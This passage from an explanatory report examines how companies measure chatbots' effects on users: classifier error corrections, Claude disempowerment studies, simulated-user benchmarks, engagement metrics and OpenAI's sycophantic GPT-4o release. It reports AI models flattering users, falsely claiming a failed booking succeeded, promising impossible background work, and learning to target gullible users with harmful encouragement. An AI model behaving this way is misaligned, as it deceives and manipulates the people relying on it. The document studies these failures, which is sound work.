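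They also tracked how each heavy user's conversations changed. Emotional signs mostly held steady or declined, and increased for a small minority. Some of the decline may be regression to the mean, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. The analysis also left out anyone with fewer than 14 days of use, about half the group, so it would miss someone who became intensely attached to ChatGPT and gave it up after ten days.

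Long conversations can make heavy users look more emotional than they are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100, and one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation. It will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. Phang and colleagues corrected for this in data from the trial that ran alongside the log study. They estimated how often a fixed number of randomly chosen messages would include a flagged one. This lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat relative to other people's, but the overall pattern remained.

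### Rare events and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Category | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
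| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. These are possible signs, not diagnoses, and adding the rows would count some people more than once. The yearly share would be higher than the weekly share if different people were in crisis at different times.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

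Suppose 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier gives a rate of about 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39%, are true cases, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

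If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate. The flagged users consist of the true cases it caught and the other users it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this into a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

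true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the flagged rate is 0.001629, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.999:

(0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000629 ÷ 0.899 ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the company thought that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.13%, and if it thought the figure was 0.15%, the formula would give 0.01%. If the classifier wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 users whom people have labeled as showing no signs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At the upper end, the expected number of false alarms is greater than the total number of users flagged, so the formula gives a negative rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*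 (2024) describes this flaw, which is most likely to matter when the condition is rare.

Checking the flagged cases is usually a better use of the labellers' time. If they read the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users and confirm 39%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That puts the rate of confirmed cases between 0.055% and 0.071% of all users. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 to allow for missed cases gives 0.06% to 0.08%.

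Sensitivity is harder to measure. Only about 1 in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case, so people could read thousands of conversations without finding one. A looser classifier can produce a shortlist for them to read. Companies can also test the classifier on invented examples, but those may be more blatant than real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction software, describes an extreme case in which a judge with low sensitivity reported no faults. Correcting a count of zero requires human labels.

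The correction also assumes that error rates stay the same throughout the data, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes when applying it to scientific peer reviews. If a chatbot becomes popular with horror writers, the classifier may wrongly flag more people, making psychosis seem to be rising.

OpenAI didn't give its classifiers' error rates with the October figures or say whether it had corrected for them. It reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so their agreement doesn't show whether the number of users in distress is accurate. OpenAI also estimated that its latest update had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, but this is a change in the model's behaviour and doesn't show how users fared afterwards.

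### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether Claude leaves people less in control of their own beliefs and choices. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations in which disempowerment could happen. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might ask it to decide who is right in every argument or to script each message to a romantic interest.

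The study used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out 93% as irrelevant, and a larger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for distorting someone's view of reality as severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

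The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people may not realise that they have been misled, or may not come back to tell Claude. But false alarms could make the figures too high, and the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check these classifiers against.

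The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.02% of conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-fifths of the 0.048%.

To check the main severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of well under 1%. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which would make the published rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The contrast between relationships and software is more believable than either exact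 figure, because the classifier's errors would have to differ greatly between the two topics to create an eightfold gap.

A classifier meant to find people who treated Claude as their master also flagged people who made Claude call *them* "Master". Summaries of the flagged conversations revealed this mistake, which the total alone would not have shown.

The 0.076% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because it is a share of conversations in which Claude's replies might mislead someone, while OpenAI's figure is a share of people who show signs of illness.

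### Looking for problems in how users react

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI starts from users' reactions to search for problems it hasn't defined in advance. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then examine whether ChatGPT did something that might explain it. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

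In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it misread an ambiguous request and wrote spreadsheet code that deleted all of someone's data. A tester reading that code beforehand might have missed the mistake, which became obvious only when the user complained.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes them a good place to look for violations, but they may contain only a small share of them. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely to contain a violation, they make up 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18% of the conversations with violations.

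The method is particularly likely to miss harms that people enjoy. When Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

### What the logs leave out

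Two people who each spend an hour a night telling a chatbot about their day may have logs that look the same, even if one has dinner with friends first and the other has spoken to nobody all week, unless they mention it. Phang and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't collect even basic facts such as users' gender or familiarity with AI.

Logs also don't show what happens to people after they stop using a product. Someone who disappears after a month of distressed messages may have recovered, gone into hospital or switched to another chatbot. If the people who are harmed most tend to leave, their departure can make the average conversation happier even as the harm gets worse. A company can at least compare how often flagged users stop using the product with how often similar unflagged users do.

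Most importantly, logs can't show whether the chatbot caused what they record. In ChatGPT's logs, voice conversations set off most of the emotional classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They think the logs differed because people who wanted an emotional connection chose voice.

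Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the conversations that Claude users rated, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But the overall rise was gradual, and it may have happened because different people started leaving ratings or because the same people became more willing to confide in Claude. A shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it, because the rates also rose within those topics.

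### Linking logs to surveys

If users agree, researchers can match their conversations to what they say about their lives. Phang and colleagues could do this for about 400 of the 4,076 people who answered their survey. People who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to express affection and seek support in their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, although it doesn't show whether seeing ChatGPT as a friend is good for people. The survey also recorded views that rarely appear in logs, such as whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT.

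In a stronger study, researchers would invite a random sample of users, explain exactly which records they would use, and measure participants' loneliness and contact with friends at the start and three months later. They would also collect email addresses so they could reach people who had stopped using the chatbot. They could then check whether a flag for dependence predicts that someone will see less of their friends or mainly identifies people who were already isolated.

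People who agree to join the study may differ from those who refuse. The company can partly check this by running the same classifiers on everyone's conversations and comparing the rates for participants and other users. If 2% of participants show signs of dependence and 4% of other users do, dependent people are probably less likely to join. To see whether joining makes participants more guarded, researchers can compare their conversations from before and after the invitation, if participants consent to the use of both.

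### Why outsiders can seldom check the figures

Researchers outside a company can't redraw its sample or relabel its conversations without access to private data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have a commercial reason to withhold usage data, because competitors could use it to learn about their customers. Public collections of chats are a poor substitute. WildChat has many requests for help writing prompts for image generators, and another collection has many conversations in which people were testing what a model could do.

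Publishing classifiers lets outsiders look for mistakes in the definitions and test the classifiers on chats that people donate. OpenAI released the instructions for its emotional classifiers, which let Steven Adler run them on Brooks's transcript. Sharma and colleagues released theirs so that researchers could compare different companies' chatbots. But outsiders still can't find out how often the classifiers are wrong on a company's own data.

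In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and used Anthropic's analysis system to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously allowed public, independent studies of its usage data. But Anthropic paid for the analyses, left out business customers and reviewed every group summary before sharing it.

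An independent auditor could check the classifier without taking any conversations out of the company. With users' consent, clinicians working under a confidentiality agreement could label random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and publish the classifier's error rates. Anyone could then put those rates into the correction formula to see how far off the company's figure might be.

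## Simulated users and automated judges in place of people

A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't run a three-month study of each version, and it can't ethically test an unfinished model on suicidal teenagers. Developers therefore often have one language model play the user (a *simulated user*) and another score the conversation (a *judge model*). *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tests cost less than 3% as much as tests with people. The scores describe how a chatbot behaves with a simulated user, and only a comparison with real users can show whether those scores predict its effects on people.

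### How ImpactBench tests a chatbot

ImpactBench covers psychological effects (such as learning and emotional health), physical ones (such as safety, privacy and money) and social ones (such as relationships and legal rights). Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built and ran it in five steps.

1. *Define the behaviours.* The researchers held a two-day workshop, invited experts to submit criteria backed by evidence, and adapted existing tests. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics and the team's own experts corrected them. Of the 809 metrics, 460 describe something a chatbot should do and 349 something it should avoid, such as calling the user by a pet name.
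2. *Write the users.* Another model wrote three scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. A scenario gives the user's circumstances and goal, and some moves to make along the way. For example, a learner who wants the chatbot to choose a course for them might mention in the third message that enrolment is about to close.
3. *Generate the conversations.* Claude Sonnet 5 played the users for up to six turns, because experts had rated it the most realistic of six candidates. Its instructions called for short messages that revealed things gradually, and software added typing errors. With ten chatbots, this made 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.
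4. *Score them.* GPT-5.6 Luna read each conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers didn't tell it whether the behaviour counted as good or bad.
5. *Report the uncertainty.* The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.2% to 71.0%. If those 27,600 conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points instead of 2.4. But each metric accounts for 60 similar conversations, so the researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole metrics. Even this interval leaves out the variation that would come from running the simulated users and the judge again.

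### What the ten chatbots did

| Model | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
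| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a student for ideas but, when pressed, wrote the whole essay. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user weigh a job offer but, when the user demanded a definite answer, replied, "Turn down this offer." A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed both failures.

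Some results may reflect faults in the test. All ten models failed seven metrics about taking over a person's planning in every conversation, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say these criteria need checking before anyone attributes the failures to the models. The scenarios are also stress tests, so their results don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary conversations. This limit applies to the finding that the models avoided behaviours that build emotional dependence in 35% of the relevant conversations.

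### Checking the judge

When the judge scored 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. Nineteen outside experts also reviewed a sample. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This figure seems to rest on at most 36 conversations, nine for each of the four metrics that several experts rated. On those metrics, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore come from criteria that people can't apply consistently either.

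Random errors by a judge make chatbots look more alike. Suppose one chatbot truly passes 30% of its tests and another passes 70%, and the judge wrongly fails 17% of the answers that should pass and wrongly passes 17% of those that should fail. The first chatbot's score will be 0.83 × 30 + 0.17 × 70 ≈ 37%, and the second's will be about 63%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 26, but the order stays the same.

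Errors that favour one chatbot are more serious because they can change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge and also one of the chatbots being ranked. It came second, behind another GPT-5.6 model. On desirable behaviour, the next two places went to Claude models, one that had drafted the metrics and one that had played the users. These may be better chatbots, but a judge model may also give higher scores to behaviour that resembles its own. Dou and colleagues checked five judge models for this bias in a writing task and found no evidence of it. To check for it in ImpactBench, judge models from other companies could score a sample of the same conversations.

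### Do simulated scores predict what happens to people?

The best evidence for simulated users comes from studies that rank chatbots by how much people like them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and description of their own values. The simulated users put the four chatbots in the same average order as the participants did, and the strength of the preferences also matched closely (a correlation of 0.98).

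A simulated user picked the same favourite chatbot as the person it was imitating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A developer could use such a simulation to find the most popular chatbot, but not to learn which people it suits.

Dou and colleagues compared ratings of nine chatbots that helped people with maths problems or writing. When the simulated users had detailed profiles, ratings from their conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for writing, averaged over groups of conversations. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. However, the researchers had extracted the profiles, including which mathematical concepts each person struggled with, from the conversations they were trying to reproduce, and a company testing an unreleased chatbot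 has no such conversations.

Both studies also compare one set of ratings with another. Even a perfect prediction of the Turkish students' opinions of their maths chatbot would not have shown that they had learned less with it.

Simulations have done worse at predicting how well people complete a task. Simulated patients did not predict people's failures in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, perhaps because real users often left out information the chatbot needed. In *VeriSim* (2026), several medical models scored 16 to 22 points lower when simulated patients communicated less clearly.

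Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in customer service. They gave 451 people and 31 simulated users the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Many simulated customers volunteered every detail at once and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A prompt written to correct these faults made some behaviours more human but made the overall match worse.

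### When simulated users react differently

Simulated users can be used to test for flattery or dependence only if they respond to a chatbot's behaviour as people would. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Among real users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the chatbot seemed factually wrong, and sometimes argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold.

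A developer using such a simulated user would learn how a chatbot copes with fact-checking, but not whether it gives in to someone who dislikes being contradicted. After a challenge, two Claude models changed their behaviour about as much as people did, although they objected far more often overall. Developers therefore need to check each simulated user separately, for its reactions as well as its average behaviour.

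Differences can also build up over a conversation. In PRISM-X, the chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply when a real person became more flattering, but less when a simulated user did. A developer who read only simulated conversations could therefore miss people and chatbots flattering each other more and more. Kirk and colleagues also found that the simulated users were much more flattering than people from their first responses onwards. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better, but they need to be tested.

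Simulated patients with depression seem to recover unrealistically fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in recorded conversations about depression. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people's messages were still stuck on the problem, while the simulated patients began moving on by about the third turn. A chatbot that did nothing useful might therefore appear to help. Because real therapy records are private, the human conversations were crowdsourced or acted, so even this comparison doesn't show how closely the simulations match patients in treatment.

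Looking realistic is a weaker test than predicting outcomes. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants identified virtual patients' replies less accurately than chance. But a reply can sound exactly like a patient's even when a real patient would have said nothing at that point.

### Language models as survey respondents

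Researchers also openly use language models to answer questionnaires in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces these "silicon samples" to work in which a model, given descriptions of people's backgrounds, reproduced broad patterns in US political surveys. Later studies found that models often match average answers but not the variation around them. Models also flatten the views of smaller countries and groups, according to research reviewed in *Population Fidelity* (2026). *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) notes that people aged 65 or over are among the groups models represent worst by default.

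When simulated users vary less than real ones, they can hide the people a safety study is meant to find. Suppose both groups average 45 on a loneliness scale, but the standard deviation is 10 for real users and 5 for simulated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 670 in 10,000 real users score above 60, but only about 13 in 10,000 simulated users do. The smaller spread also exaggerates effects measured in standard deviations. A 2-point change is 0.2 SD among real users but 0.4 SD among simulated ones.

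Models simulate individuals more accurately when given more information about them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite simulations of 1,000 people based on long interviews with them. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a company can't use this method without first interviewing people.

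Language models can imitate people's answers realistically and still misestimate how an intervention affects those people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 participants in an experiment on ways to change beliefs and behaviour related to climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the realism of the answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the estimated effects. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

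The models were worst at predicting what people would do. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in one model's answers, so that model overstated how much people act on their beliefs. A simulated user's answer that it would call a friend is therefore poor evidence that a real user would.

Simulated experiments also find too many effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. At those rates, a significant result in a simulation is almost no evidence that the effect is real.

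Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because changing the treatment in a prompt can also change the person the model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) treats this as a form of confounding. If the prompt describes someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour a day, the model may simulate a person who was lonelier to begin with. The simulated experiment then has the same weakness as a survey that compares people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't.

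### What a good score leaves out

ImpactBench's conversations last six turns, while Allan Brooks's delusions developed over three weeks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues plan much longer tests, which could reveal whether a chatbot's behaviour gets worse over time. But longer tests won't show the effect on the user, because a simulated user has no friendships or sleep for the chatbot to disrupt. If a simulated user reports feeling lonelier after a simulated month, that report is only text a model generated to match what a lonely person would say.

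The researchers acknowledge this limit, but their public website makes it easy to forget. It displays an "AI Nutrition Label" that gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69) for "Overall Impact". A parent could reasonably take this to mean that one chatbot is better for children, although nobody has compared their effects on children. "Behaviour in simulated conversations" would describe the scores more accurately than "Overall Impact".

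### Validating a simulation

Suppose a company wants to use simulated conversations to predict emotional dependence.

1. It chooses about five versions of a chatbot that should differ, including one designed to be distant and one designed to be clingy. It writes down how closely the two methods must agree.
2. It randomly assigns people to the versions and measures their dependence at the start, after a month and again later.
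3. A separate team runs the simulation on the same versions without seeing the human results.
4. The company compares the rankings. Three versions will fall into the right order by luck one time in six, but five will do so only one time in 120.
5. It compares the sizes of the differences. If dependence-building replies rise from 10% to 20% of the simulated total and people's dependence rises by 0.01 SD, the ranking is right but the warning is exaggerated.
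6. It repeats the comparison for groups such as teenagers and isolated people, since a good match on average may hide a bad one for them.
7. It checks again when the chatbot, the simulated user or the judge changes.

Detecting differences of 0.2 SD between any two of the five versions would take about 5 × 393 ≈ 2,000 people, or about 700 if scores at the start predict later scores well. That is expensive, but the company doesn't need to repeat the full trial for every update. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulated users and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single validation study with 1,101 people and an automated evaluation designed to be rerun for each new chatbot. One validation is much better than none, but it becomes less convincing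 as chatbots change.

Researchers can also combine simulated and human data. Suppose 10,000 simulated users average 40 on a dependence scale. For 300 real people, actual scores average 46 and simulated scores average 41. The simulated scores are 5 points too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 40 + 5 = 45. Hullman and colleagues favour such *statistical calibration* for testing hypotheses because, under stated assumptions, the model's errors don't bias the result. If the simulation predicts individuals poorly, calibration only slightly reduces the number of people needed. With a correlation of 0.3 between simulated and real scores, the reduction is at most 0.3² = 9%.

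### What simulation can do without validation

A single simulated conversation can prove that a chatbot can give a bad reply. If the chatbot tells a simulated teenager to keep their friendship with it secret from their parents, developers can fix that without knowing how often it happens or how many teenagers would obey. Simulation is particularly useful for dangerous situations, such as a user describing a suicide plan, because clinicians can judge the reply without putting anyone at risk. But if a chatbot passes, developers learn only that these simulated users didn't make it fail.

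Simulated users can also help researchers prepare a study with people. They can reveal that a task is confusing or that the software crashes on the tenth message, and suggest which of 20 chatbot designs to try first. Researchers should treat any apparent effects as ideas to test with people, and should not use those effects to decide how many participants they need.

Developers can also compare successive versions of a chatbot by keeping the scenarios, simulated user and judge the same. If the new version claims to have feelings in 30% of conversations and the old one did so in 10%, its behaviour has probably changed, provided the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Developers can then read the conversations to find out why and include that behaviour in the next study with people.

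## Product tests, user ratings and the decision to release

After testing a new version of a chatbot with simulated users, a company usually tries it on real ones. In an *A/B test*, it randomly gives some users the new version and others the current one, then compares what the two groups do. With hundreds of thousands of users, the test can show very reliably that an update caused a difference, but the usual measures provide little evidence of whether that difference is good for people.

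| Measure | What it records | Why it can rise when people are no better off |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | How someone felt about one reply, if they bothered to rate it | Flattery is pleasant, and a wrong answer can look right until later |
| Choice between two replies | Which one someone preferred on reading them | People may choose the more confident reply without checking it |
| Return rate | The share of users who come back within a day or a week | People may return out of habit or loneliness, or because the first answer didn't solve their problem |

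A company's user ratings and return visits can be higher for a conversation that harms someone than for one that helps them. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that their plan for a café is brilliant. The user gives the chatbot a thumbs-up, comes back every day to work on the menu, and loses their savings. Another user gives it a thumbs-down and never returns after learning that they owe tax, but avoids a fine because of the answer. People can also want more of something they enjoy less and less, as some did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

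OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This reasoning is more convincing for people who use ChatGPT to fix code than for someone who returns every night for confirmation that their neighbours are spying on them.

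### Choices made on impulse

Companies that rely on return rates assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

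Their model of an online platform splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Suppose each item is worth 2 points to a user who still wants more and nothing to one who has had enough. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth 1 point. After each item there is a 20% chance that the user has had enough, so they want five items on average. If a user who has had enough still has a chance p of continuing on impulse after each item, they will consume another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average.

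| Version of the platform | Items wanted | Items consumed on impulse | Total items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| More tempting (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| More tempting still (p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| More worthwhile (10 items wanted, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

A company that measured only visit length would count the changes from 6 items to 9 and from 6 to 11 as improvements, although one made users worse off and the other made them better off. In the third version, a user who foresees what will happen stays away. Engagement can therefore rise steadily and then collapse as people quit, and the company may discover its mistake only after losing them.

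Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. They also assume that what users want on reflection is good for them, which is debatable because people can disapprove of harmless pleasures. They had social media in mind, but a chatbot that ends every reply by offering to do more may tempt people in much the same way. They suggest that even a small amount of data other than engagement can help a platform distinguish content that users value from content they just find hard to resist. A chatbot company could, for example, ask some users a week later whether they were glad to have spent the time.

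### How an average hides a harmed minority

The average could mislead even a company that measured wellbeing directly. If an update raised the wellbeing of 99% of users by 0.03 points and lowered that of the other 1% by a full point, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, the average would still rise by about 0.02 points.

0.99 × 0.03 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02

The update looks like an improvement because the average rises, but in a product with 800 million users it would harm 8 million of them. A larger test would make this mistaken conclusion more convincing. With 50,000 people in each group, the gain of 0.02 would be about three times its standard error, which most companies would regard as a clear success.

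Analyzing the right subgroup would reveal the harm. If everyone harmed is among the heaviest 5% of users, a fifth of that subgroup loses a point and the rest gain 0.03, for an average loss of about 0.18 points. With 2,500 heavy users in each test group, the company would almost certainly detect a loss of that size.

Training a model on users' ratings can make it treat a minority of them worse than the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but gullible or dependent users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model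 learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it behaved well with the others.

In another setting, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rated the false confirmation highly. The trained models often did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real products behave this way. It does show that a model could earn excellent average ratings and pass a safety test while targeting vulnerable people.

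### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually detailed account of a release that went wrong. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already updated it five times since May 2024. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

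OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did generally well on offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users.

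In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it too often tried to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

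OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so nobody could quantify the testers' unease. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the release checks. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

A few experts disliked the model, but its scores were good. OpenAI chose to launch it because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

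Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The fuller account on 2 May described the launch as "the wrong call" and said the A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

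According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI had released it in late March and didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but OpenAI's public account described the restored model as more balanced. It probably was more balanced than HH, but that is a low standard for a product with 500 million weekly users. People noticed HH's blatant flattery within two days, but GG, which flattered users more mildly, stayed in use for months.

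### Weighing a vague warning against a precise number

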